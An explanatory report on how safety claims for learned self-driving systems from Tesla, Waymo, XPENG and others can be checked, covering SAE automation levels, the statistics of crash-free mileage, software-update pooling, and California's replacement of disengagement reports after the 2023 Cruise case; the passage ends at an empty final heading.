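# Verifying safety claims for end-to-end learned driving systems when companies dispute each other's data

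## What does a claim that a learned driving system is safe say?

A learned driving system uses neural networks to steer, brake and accelerate a car. Engineers train the networks on large amounts of recorded driving instead of writing a rule for every situation. Tesla sells such a system to car owners. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a taxi service with another, and the British firm Wayve and the Chinese carmaker XPENG have their own. Companies publish figures meant to show that their cars are safe, often safer than human drivers, and rivals, regulators and researchers dispute those figures. Much of the disagreement arises because a typical claim leaves so much unspecified, starting with who or what was driving.

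### Who is driving

The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0, a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. At Level 1, the car handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, called driver assistance, it handles both, but a human driver must supervise at all times. From Level 3 up, the system performs the complete driving task, and only systems at these levels are called automated driving systems (ADS). A Level 3 system may still prompt the person to take over. A Level 4 system must reach a safe stop without help, and a Level 5 system would work anywhere a person could drive.

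An ADS below Level 5 also has operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and places its makers designed it for. These are usually called its operational design domain (ODD). Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of one feature meant for freeway traffic jams and another meant for a single neighbourhood in good weather. Levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip.

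An SAE level describes how a driving feature is meant to be used, not how well it drives. Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence page for European regulators, quotes the SAE standard as saying that the level "expresses the design intention for the feature". Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 because Tesla makes the driver responsible, however much of the trip the software handles. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), says Tesla also runs taxis with nobody inside in Austin, Houston and Dallas. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* reports that XPENG plans a Level 4 taxi that uses VLA 2.0, the model in its consumer cars. The same kind of network can therefore be used with or without a supervisor.

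This difference matters a great deal for safety evidence, because the crash record of a Level 2 system reflects the human and the machine together. Tesla openly lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision rates, and argues that judging the software's manoeuvres alone would misrepresent the product. That is fair for a supervised product, but it also means that nobody can apply the figures to the same software driving alone.

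### One camera frame, three designs

Suppose the front camera records a cyclist pulling out around a parked van.

In a modular pipeline, the frame passes through separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns it into a list: one cyclist, 18 metres ahead, moving left. Prediction adds the paths the cyclist may take over the next few seconds. Planning scores possible paths for the car and picks one, and control converts it into steering and braking. If the car hits the cyclist, an inspector can check each program's output to find out whether the cyclist was missing from the list, the forecast was wrong, or the planner chose badly despite good information. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, credit the modular design with failures that are fairly easy to interpret. Its weakness is that information can be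 lost between programs. If the list has no field for the cyclist's glance over the shoulder, the planner never receives that information.

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor input into a planned path or control commands, without hand-written rules between the stages. Tesla's version combines frames from several cameras with perhaps 30 seconds of history. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, put the input at about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network reduces to roughly two, one for the next steering command and one for the next acceleration. The network need not produce a list of detected objects, such as cyclists, at any point in between. An inspector has the video and the commands, but no programmer assigned a meaning to the numbers the network computes between them.

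Tesla answers that engineers can also prompt the network for objects, traffic lights, road boundaries, a 3D map of occupied space, or an explanation in plain language. Elluswamy describes using such outputs to trace a wrong action back to its source. The inspector has a good lead if the cyclist is missing from these outputs, but finding the cyclist there shows only that the information was available, not that the steering command depended on it. Elluswamy called everything except the control actions auxiliary. Guan and colleagues warn that joint training can also produce shortcuts, such as a network that relies too much on the car's own motion or its route and too little on the camera images.

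A learned driving system that outputs only steering and throttle commands is hard to constrain. Constraining it is easier if it outputs a planned path for the next few seconds, because a separate program can check the path for collisions or road departures before the car follows it.

Waymo's design falls between the two. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes two components that process camera images in parallel. One combines them with lidar (laser ranging) and radar data to produce a set of objects and embeddings (learned strings of numbers). The other is a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. A "world decoder" uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and generate a path, which a separate onboard validation layer then checks. The inspector can read the objects,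 the forecast, the proposed path and the validation result. The inspector can't read the embeddings, which the decoder also uses, so the readable objects are only part of what the decision is based on.

### Which systems are end-to-end

The term "end-to-end" has become "increasingly overloaded", as Guan and colleagues put it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that the term describes a way of training, not an architecture, so engineers can keep separate modules and still send error signals back through all of them. Tesla, Wayve and Waymo all qualify under that definition, though their architectures differ.

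Tesla is near the pure end. XPENG places itself there too. Its VLA 2.0 model goes directly from vision to action, without first putting the scene into language as earlier models did. XPENG removed this step for efficiency and response time, but doing so also removed text that an inspector might have read. End-to-end designs became the dominant approach in China over the year to March 2026, according to Monika's article *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* in the trade outlet Gasgoo.

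Wayve is harder to classify. It trains a single foundation model for the whole driving task, but Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram and could not find an explanation of how it works.

Waymo's design is the furthest from pure end-to-end learning, and the company promotes this as an advantage. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end systems and describes as non-negotiable the validation layer, which tests each path against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Tesla's Elluswamy grants that modular systems are easier to debug but thinks their potential is limited, since nobody can specify in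 code how bad a deep puddle is compared with briefly using an empty oncoming lane. Both companies have a commercial interest in defending their approach, and Understanding AI suspects that the real differences are smaller than either side admits.

They are still large enough to limit what the driving record can prove. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles test a learned planner together with lidar, radar, detailed maps and a checker, and Waymo gives no figure for how often the checker overrules the planner. The crash record could be the same whether the planner proposed a dangerous path every day or never did. Tesla's billions of supervised miles come from something closer to a pure end-to-end model, but with a person as the checker. Neither record shows how such a model performs with nothing to catch its mistakes. Tesla's driverless taxis come closest to testing that.

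### The seven parts of a claim

Take the sentence "our system is ten times safer than a human". Underneath it is a ratio of two rates:

(human crashes ÷ human miles) ÷ (system crashes ÷ system miles) = 10

Nobody can fill in those four numbers without first settling seven things.

A claim that "our system" is safe needs to specify the software version. Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.7* (2026) dates Tesla's FSD v14.3.1 to April 14, 2026, and Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) dates v14.3.4 to June 15. A figure averaged over a year therefore covers several versions, and the one now on the road may be better or worse than the average.

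The claim also needs to specify operating conditions, because crash rates differ from road to road. In Tesla's North American data for 2025, highways made up 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of the miles people drove manually in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. If crashes per mile were three times as high off the highway, and FSD were exactly as safe as a person on every road, FSD would still have about 17% fewer crashes per mile overall, only because a larger share of its miles were on highways. Tesla accounts for this by comparing crash rates on the same type of road, but says it cannot do the same for weather, time of day, congestion or the difficulty of the scene.

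A safety claim also depends on whether a person was watching, ready to step in. This used to be a yes-or-no question. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* reports that in September 2026 Tesla announced a version of FSD that can take control during manual driving when a crash is imminent and emergency braking may not be enough. Because the software may now prevent some crashes during manual driving, just as supervising drivers already prevent some of the software's, "manual" miles are a less clean comparison.

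A claim that a system is "safer" needs an outcome threshold, the severity at which a crash counts. Tesla defines a "major collision" as one in which an airbag or another irreversible restraint deploys. The claim also needs exposure, the amount of driving over which the crashes were counted, and preferably the crash count. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million. The claim needs an attribution window too, the time after a system is switched off during which a crash still counts as its own. Without one, a crash wouldn't count against a system that handed over control a second before impact. Tesla's window is five seconds, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*.

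The last part of the claim is the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers with which the system is compared. The choice of benchmark can triple the result. On arterial roads, the main through routes outside the highway network, Tesla puts FSD's major collision rate 69% below that of its manually driven cars with active safety features, and 90% below that of its older cars without them. The same FSD crashes and miles therefore make FSD about three times safer or ten times safer, depending on the benchmark. The older cars also covered far fewer arterial miles in 2025, 16.5 million compared with 2.5 billion for the newer ones. For the owner of a new Tesla deciding whether to switch FSD on, the comparison with newer cars is the relevant one.

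The bare sentence contains none of the seven. "A human" only points towards a benchmark, since it could mean a sober taxi driver or the national average, drunk drivers included. A checkable version would be long and dull. It might run: release 5.2, on city streets in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, had 10 airbag crashes in 50 million miles, counting any crash within five seconds of switch-off, while human drivers on the same streets had 100 over the same distance. (Those numbers are invented.)

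Real announcements fall in between. In December 2025 Waymo claimed a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes. Two months later XPENG said that VLA 2.0 had increased the average distance between driver takeovers 13-fold, according to TechNode's *Volkswagen becomes launch customer for XPeng's VLA 2.0 model* (2026).

| Part | Waymo's claim | XPENG's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Missing | VLA 2.0, no release number |
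| Operating conditions | "Where we operate" | "Complex roads", undefined |
| Human supervision | None; fully autonomous miles | A driver who takes over |
| Outcome threshold | Serious injury | None; takeovers, not crashes |
| Exposure | Well over 100 million miles, no crash count | Missing |
| Attribution window | Missing | Missing |
| Human benchmark | "Human drivers", unspecified | None |

Waymo's separate data releases fill several of the gaps in its safety claim. XPENG's figure measures the distance between driver takeovers, not crashes. Drivers who trust a system more may take over less often, so that distance could grow without the driving getting safer.

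Even a complete crash ratio describes only past driving. Engineers who want to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It breaks a top-level goal into smaller ones until each is supported by a test, an analysis or a record. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built one for SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images and spoken-style instructions. They first worked out what could go wrong if the model obeyed a dangerous instruction at an intersection, while overtaking or in reverse, and then set goals for refusing such instructions and carrying out safe ones. The top-level goal, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe, assumes that the model uses a camera as its sensor and drives in a simulator called CARLA, and the argument doesn't support claims about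 safety outside those conditions. A crash ratio can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but it is also limited to the conditions in which it was measured.

### What people are disputing

Some disputes are about facts, such as whether a crash happened, whether the system was on five seconds before it, or how many miles the fleet drove. Logs can settle these disputes if someone outside the company can see them.

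People can also agree on the crash and mileage data and still dispute the method. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman reviewed Tesla's November 2025 report, found that none of its headline claims held up once he read the fine print, and called them "marketing puffery". Tesla replies to this kind of criticism that its main comparison is within its own fleet, with the same telemetry on both sides, and that the US average is only supporting evidence. Tesla is more careful in its European filing, where it describes its comparisons as observational associations, not causal estimates.

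Other disputes are about what a company's wording implies. Tesla renamed Autopilot "Self-Driving" on the car's screen in April 2026, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. FSD remained a Level 2 system, so the driver still had to watch the road throughout. Whether the name is misleading depends on what an ordinary buyer takes "self-driving" to mean, not on crash data, and regulators and courts end up deciding it.

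## How many miles would prove such a claim?

A company can fill in all seven parts of its claim and still have gotten its result by luck. Americans drive about 90 million miles for every road death, so a fleet that drives ten million miles without killing anyone has shown very little about its safety. We can calculate how many miles would be enough with basic statistics.

### Driving without a single death

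The usual model treats crashes as a Poisson process. Each mile carries the same small chance of a crash, λ, and a crash on one mile makes a crash on the next neither more nor less likely. Over n miles a fleet can expect λn crashes, and the probability of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k ÷ k!

The actual number of crashes varies around the expected number, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected number. A fleet with 100 expected crashes will usually have between 80 and 120, while one with four expected crashes could easily have one or seven. The precision of a crash rate estimate therefore depends on the number of crashes, and extra miles improve it only by adding crashes.

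If a fleet has no crashes at all, k is zero and the formula shrinks to e^(−λn). Call the human benchmark rate λ₀. The fleet can claim with 95% confidence to beat the benchmark once its crash-free run is so long that a fleet crashing at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of matching it:

e^(−λ₀n) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ λ₀ ≈ 3 ÷ λ₀

For deaths, the benchmark comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, so the claim would require 272 million miles without a death. The newest official rate, in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That would raise the requirement to 294 million miles, but January to June is usually the safer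 half of the year, so the full-year rate is the better benchmark. Location makes a bigger difference, since the requirement is 197 million miles at Mississippi's 2025 rate (1.52) and 526 million at Massachusetts's (0.57).

One death raises the total requirement from 272 million miles to 431 million, and a second raises it to 572 million. Even fleets that are safer than human drivers will often fail to complete 272 million miles without a death. The chance of success is only 22% for a fleet twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe.

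### Showing a 20% improvement

A more realistic test allows for some crashes and checks whether there are fewer than human drivers would have had. Let B = λ₀n be the number of crashes expected of human drivers over the same miles. A fleet that is 20% safer would have 0.8B crashes on average.

The test needs a pass mark that a fleet no safer than human drivers would reach only 5% of the time. That fleet's count has a standard deviation of √B, and 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, so the pass mark is B − 1.645√B. A fleet that really is 20% safer should pass most of the time, and statisticians commonly ask for 80%, which they call the test's power. This fleet's count has a standard deviation of √(0.8B), and 80% of a bell curve lies below a point 0.842 standard deviations above the middle. Setting that point equal to the pass mark gives

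0.8B + 0.842√(0.8B) = B − 1.645√B

√B = (1.645 + 0.842 × √0.8) ÷ 0.2 = 11.99, so B ≈ 144

The fleet must therefore drive as many miles as it would take human drivers to have 144 crashes. If the claim is true, the fleet should have about 115 crashes over that distance, and it passes if it has 124 or fewer. An exact Poisson calculation confirms the bell-curve approximation, giving a false-pass chance of just under 5% and power of about 81%.

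How far 144 crashes is depends on what counts as a crash:

| Outcome | Human benchmark per million miles | Event-free miles to beat it | Miles to show a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.011 | 272 million | 13.1 billion |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million | 690 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 89 million |
| Police-reported crash | 3.3 | 0.9 million | 44 million |
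| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 38 million |

The police-reported rate is national, for 2022. The injury and airbag rates are the ones Waymo uses for the city streets where it operates. City streets have more crashes, and Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, so the injury rate can be higher than the police-reported rate. The death rate counts people killed, while the other rates count crashed vehicles. Crashed vehicles are the right unit for a fleet, because most collisions involve two vehicles and either could belong to the fleet. Nationally there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so a company or critic who uses the wrong figure will be off by a factor of 1.7.

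A fleet needs less than a hundredth as many miles to show a 20% drop in airbag crashes as it would to show the same drop in deaths, so companies have a good reason to report milder outcomes. But readers then have to assume that deaths fall along with airbag deployments, and a learned system's rare mistakes may not resemble a human driver's. The mildest outcomes are also the hardest to define consistently. Companies must tell NHTSA about bumps that no driver would report to the police. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort 2,450 of these reports and found that only 19% to 26% described crashes serious enough for a police report. Comparing them all with the police-reported benchmark would make the fleets look four or five times worse than they are.

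The number of miles needed depends as much on the size of the improvement as on the outcome being measured. If a fleet cuts deaths by 80% instead of 20%, about 570 million miles will usually be enough to show that it has a lower death rate than the benchmark. A 5% cut would take more than 200 billion miles.

### The RAND study, ten years on

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Google's self-driving cars had then covered about 1.3 million miles. Using the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched this rate, 8.8 billion to measure its own death rate to within 20%, and 11 billion to show a 20% improvement. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and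 night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 518 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation and pilot schemes.

Their figure of 11 billion miles is lower than the 13.1 billion above mainly because their formula also uses the safer fleet's smaller scatter to set the pass mark. This reduces the expected deaths at the benchmark rate from 144 to 124. With a strict 5% limit on false passes, a test of that size would have a power of about 74%, not 80%, but this correction doesn't weaken their argument.

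Kalra and Paddock's assumption of a hundred-car fleet is out of date. Waymo (2026) had data on just over 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July. It had already passed the distances Kalra and Paddock calculated for showing a 20% improvement, which were 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes. But the 275 million miles count as proof only if nobody dies, and Waymo itself says it has not driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

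Only Tesla has logged billions of miles. Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026) reports that supervised FSD had passed 10 billion miles by May 4, 2026, with the fleet adding about 29 million a day in late April. If that pace held, it passed 11 billion in June and 13.1 billion in August. But a driver was watching during those miles, and Kalra and Paddock were asking about cars that drive themselves. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Tesla's robotaxis reached 10 million miles in December 2026, but Kothari could not establish whether that total includes supervised driving. Even if it doesn't, the total is under 4% of the 275 million.

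### What the simple model leaves out

The calculation treats the human benchmark as a known number. Kalra and Paddock acknowledged that it is uncertain, and that a proper comparison of two uncertain rates would need even more miles. Random error in the benchmark matters little, however, because human drivers drive so many miles. Waymo tested this by holding its own record fixed, at 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, and varying the number of human miles behind the benchmark. Beyond 100 million human miles, the margin of error barely changed.

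Systematic error is a bigger problem because more driving doesn't reduce it. Nationally, an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark to account for them. If the police in some city did receive reports of every injury crash, a fleet no safer than the local drivers would look 32% safer. The benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025, so a fleet with a rate 20% below the 2021 figure would only have matched the average in 2025.

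Crashes also come in clusters. Every car in a fleet may run the same network, so a flaw that causes one crash can cause several more before engineers fix it, and one storm can affect dozens of cars at once. Deaths cluster too, because a single crash can kill several people. If clustering doubles the variance of the count, the test needs twice as many expected crashes, 288 instead of 144.

The mix of roads also changes as a fleet expands. Waymo's benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Analysts can adjust for these differences by weighting the benchmark according to where the fleet drives, but this doesn't show how the fleet would perform in a new city.

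### Do old miles count after an update?

The model's most awkward assumption is that λ stays constant, because companies keep changing the software. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers. Strictly, the mile count should restart with every update.

No fleet could then show a 20% reduction in deaths. At its late-April pace, Tesla's entire supervised fleet would have driven about 1.8 billion miles in the two months between v14.3.1 and v14.3.4. Waymo pools all its driverless miles. It argues that splitting the data leaves too few crashes in each part, that recent miles outweigh old ones because the fleet keeps growing, and that safety researchers have long pooled data this way, even combining several manufacturers' emergency braking systems to estimate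 the technology's overall effect. Waymo says the pooled record measures its overall effect on safety, and that it uses a separate process to decide whether a new release is safe.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes a more general argument for using earlier evidence. It argues that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its accident-free miles. Nobody builds such a car without taking precautions, so the calculation should measure how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. In a toy example where the fleet's death rate can only be the human rate or a tenth of it, someone who starts out undecided needs about 297 million death-free miles to be 95% sure of the lower rate, while someone who is already 90% sure needs only 75 million. In a dispute between companies, however, the other side won't accept that initial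 confidence.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by contrast, holds that tests must use the same version of the software as the claim, and that data from earlier versions is probably unusable for machine-learned components because nobody can explain how the models work. Engineers can often show which parts of conventional code an update left unchanged, but retraining an end-to-end model can change its behaviour anywhere. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites several papers by Strigini on carrying evidence across a change, including one that relies on prior confidence that the software is free of faults, which is a lot to assume about a large neural network.

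Pooling can also hide a bad release. If a company has 200 million miles on old versions and 10 million on a new one that crashes twice as often, its pooled crash rate rises by less than 5%. Analyzing the new release separately helps, but it can take many miles to detect a change. Waymo has 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles. Detecting a release that doubled that rate would take around 30 million miles, and detecting one that raised it by 20% would take about 570 million, roughly twice the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. The safer a fleet is, the more miles it takes to detect a given percentage increase in its crash rate, which is one reason companies also test each update before release.

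A compromise is to count miles driven on old software but give them less weight. For example, a hypothetical fleet has 30 airbag crashes in 100 million miles on its old software and five in 10 million on the new release. At a weight of 0.2, the old record counts as six crashes in 20 million miles. Adding the new record makes 11 crashes in 30 million miles, or about 0.37 per million, compared with the human benchmark of 1.61 per million.

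| Weight on old miles | Crashes and miles counted | Estimated rate per million | 95% upper limit | Reduction supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full pooling) | 35 in 110 million | 0.32 | 0.42 | At least 74% |
| 0.2 | 11 in 30 million | 0.37 | 0.61 | At least 62% |
| 0 (new release only) | 5 in 10 million | 0.50 | 1.05 | At least 35% |

The new release does better than human drivers in every row, so two sides who disagree about the weight can still agree on that. But the data support a claim of "at least 70% fewer crashes" only with full pooling.

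The weight can be calculated with a method Jang adapts from insurers, who use it to decide how far to trust a customer's own short record. In the simplest version, a city's own record gets a weight of cτ² ÷ (cτ² + 1), where c is the city's crash count and τ measures how much crash rates vary between cities on a logarithmic scale. The same formula works for releases. If crash rates typically shift by about 10% from one release to the next (τ = 0.1), the five new crashes get a weight of 0.05, and the estimate for the new release is 0.31 per million miles. If they typically shift by a factor of about 1.6 (τ = 0.5), the weight is 0.56 and the estimate is 0.40.

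Estimating τ requires crash counts and mileage for each of many software releases. Waymo publishes more data than most companies, but its mileage downloads are broken down by place, not by software version.

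## What did California's disengagement reports measure, and why were they dropped?

Companies mostly decide what to publish about their fleets, but from 2014 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made every company that tested self-driving cars on public roads report each year how far the cars had driven and how many disengagements they had. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving because the technology failed or safety required it. Journalists divided the distance by the number of disengagements and used the result to rank companies. In April 2026 the DMV replaced the reports with a different set of measures.

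### What counted

California's legislature allowed testing on public roads in 2012, and the DMV's first testing rules followed two years later. Under those rules, which Autoblog (2014) reproduced, a company paid $150 for a one-year permit covering ten vehicles and 20 drivers, and had to carry $5 million in insurance. In 2018 the DMV added permits for testing with nobody at the wheel and for deployment, which means offering the cars to the public.

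The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. For cars without a driver, the definition covered switching off the technology to protect the car, its occupants or the public. Companies did not have to report a test driver taking over for other reasons, such as parking for lunch.

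According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the reports excluded private roads, simulation, testing in other states and any system below Level 3. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is Level 2, so the reports never included miles driven with it.

Nobody can observe whether a takeover was "required" for safety, because the takeover prevents whatever would have happened next. The company had to judge afterwards whether its own car had needed the takeover.

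The annual totals also counted every disengagement equally. In October 2021, the software in a Pony.ai test car wrongly treated a harmless rounding discrepancy as a location error and shut itself down, and within 2.5 seconds the car had hit a street sign. That counted as one disengagement, the same as a driver taking over because a cyclist ahead looked unsteady.

### Two fleets with the same software

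Suppose two companies run identical cars with identical software for 100,000 miles each, and neither has a crash. Under the same instructions, drivers would take over once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 10,000 miles in the suburbs. Company A tests mostly downtown and tells its drivers to take over whenever they have a doubt, which doubles the number of takeovers. Company B tests mostly in the suburbs. It also simulates what would have happened after each takeover, and reports only the one in four where the simulation ends badly. (All of these numbers are invented.)

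| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Downtown miles | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Suburban miles | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Takeovers under the same instructions | 82 | 28 |
| Takeovers under each company's own instructions | 164 | 28 |
| Disengagements reported | 164 | 7 |
| Miles per disengagement | 610 | 14,286 |

Company B looks 23 times better than Company A with the same product. Routes account for a factor of about three, driver instructions for two and the simulations for four. Worse, Company A can most easily catch up by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes its testing more dangerous.

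The DMV says that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people compared them anyway. In 2017, *Google's self-driving cars just got way better at driving themselves*, by Hawkins, a reporter at The Verge, covered that year's figures under the subheading "Waymo is way safe". By 2020 opinion had changed, and Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* presented them as a reminder of "how little we have to measure the success of autonomous vehicles".

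The companies disliked the metric too. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the industry as "collectively opposed" to expanding it. Companies argued that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly with a test driver aboard, and are a weaker measure of safety than others. The DMV agreed, but it described the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine one, when the legal definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. Either companies had been reporting more than the law required or the definition was too unclear to apply consistently. Both are good reasons not to rank companies by their reported disengagements.

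The crash record gives the critics some indirect support. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites a finding that 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. A car that brakes unnecessarily can be hit from behind without leaving autonomous mode, so the most common kind of crash need not involve a disengagement. A direct test would compare disengagement rates with crash rates across fleets, but the results would be hard to interpret. Attentive test drivers produce more disengagements and fewer crashes, so a fleet's low disengagement rate could mean that its drivers are less attentive.

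### The miles that went unreported

The DMV released the last set of figures in February 2026. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in California in the year to November 30, 2025, and nearly half of those miles, 4.192 million, were driverless. The DMV's release describes a disengagement as a safety driver taking control, but there was no safety driver in the car on the driverless miles.

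The larger gap was that a company operating under a deployment permit did not have to file disengagement reports. Waymo, which the California State Assembly paper describes as the only company with such a permit, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. It averaged nearly 12 million miles a year with passengers, more than the entire industry's test driving.

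Companies also no longer had to send crash reports to the DMV after deployment. They still filed some, but not all. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found no DMV report from Waymo on a six-car pileup in January 2025 that killed a man and his dog. Anyone using the DMV's files to count serious crashes would therefore have undercounted them, though the missing report doesn't mean that Waymo caused the crash or broke a rule.

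### The Cruise video

Even with a complete set of reports, the DMV would have been relying on the companies' own accounts. That reliance became a serious problem in October 2023, in a case involving Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

On October 2 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met with the California DMV the next day and played footage from the car's cameras. According to the DMV's suspension order, the footage ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13.

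On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). One of the grounds was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV wrote that Cruise's omission had hindered the agency's ability to evaluate the cars "effectively and timely". According to Digital Trends, Cruise responded that it had given the DMV "the full video".

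Cruise and the DMV agree that the DMV had the complete footage by October 13, but they dispute what Cruise showed on October 3, when the DMV was deciding whether the cars could stay on the road. The DMV had no recording of its own, so it could see only what Cruise played, and it discovered the gap because another agency happened to know more. Disengagement reports would not have helped, because the software performed both the stop and the pullover and there was no disengagement to report.

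Cruise never got back its permission to drive without a human, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The case also exposed a problem with the DMV's powers. Its only formal penalties were suspending or revoking Cruise's permits. After Cruise's cars repeatedly blocked streets and one collided with a fire truck that August, the DMV had instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

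### The April 2026 rules

On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted rules that replace the annual disengagement report with several separate measures, some of which also apply to deployed fleets.

| Measure | During testing | Deployed driverless fleets |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly, if a test driver took over because of one | Not required |
| Immobilisations | Monthly, for driverless tests | Quarterly |
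| Hard braking | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Federal format and deadlines | Federal format and deadlines |

A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to report these failures regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened next, so they can't use simulations to decide what to report, as Company B did. Companies must also file similar reports every quarter for deployed Level 3 cars, which still have a driver to fall back on.

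An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue, so somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The company must report when and where the car stopped, how long it stood there, and whether it was blocking emergency vehicles or standing on rail tracks.

The braking trigger is the most precise of the new measures. A company must report any braking in autonomous mode that cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared (roughly half the acceleration due to gravity) for at least half a second, on a road with a posted limit of 35 mph or more. The DMV raised the threshold after companies warned that an earlier draft would count harmless manoeuvres and mislead the public.

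Crash reports must follow the June 2025 version of the federal Standing General Order, even if Washington later rescinds it.

The reporting duties for testing began on August 26, 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect on April 28. Deployed fleets had to start reporting with the first full calendar quarter, July to September. The reporting sections tell companies what to send the DMV, but they don't require the DMV to publish it.

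The rules also require companies to test in stages. Before deployment, an ordinary-sized driverless car needs 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one, while heavy trucks need 500,000 at each stage. This testing can catch a system that plainly can't drive, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the system is safer than a person. At the national human rate of 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, 100,000 miles would produce an average of 0.33 crashes. A fleet that crashed twice as often as human drivers would still have about a 52% chance of completing both stages without a crash.

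### Who checks the safety case

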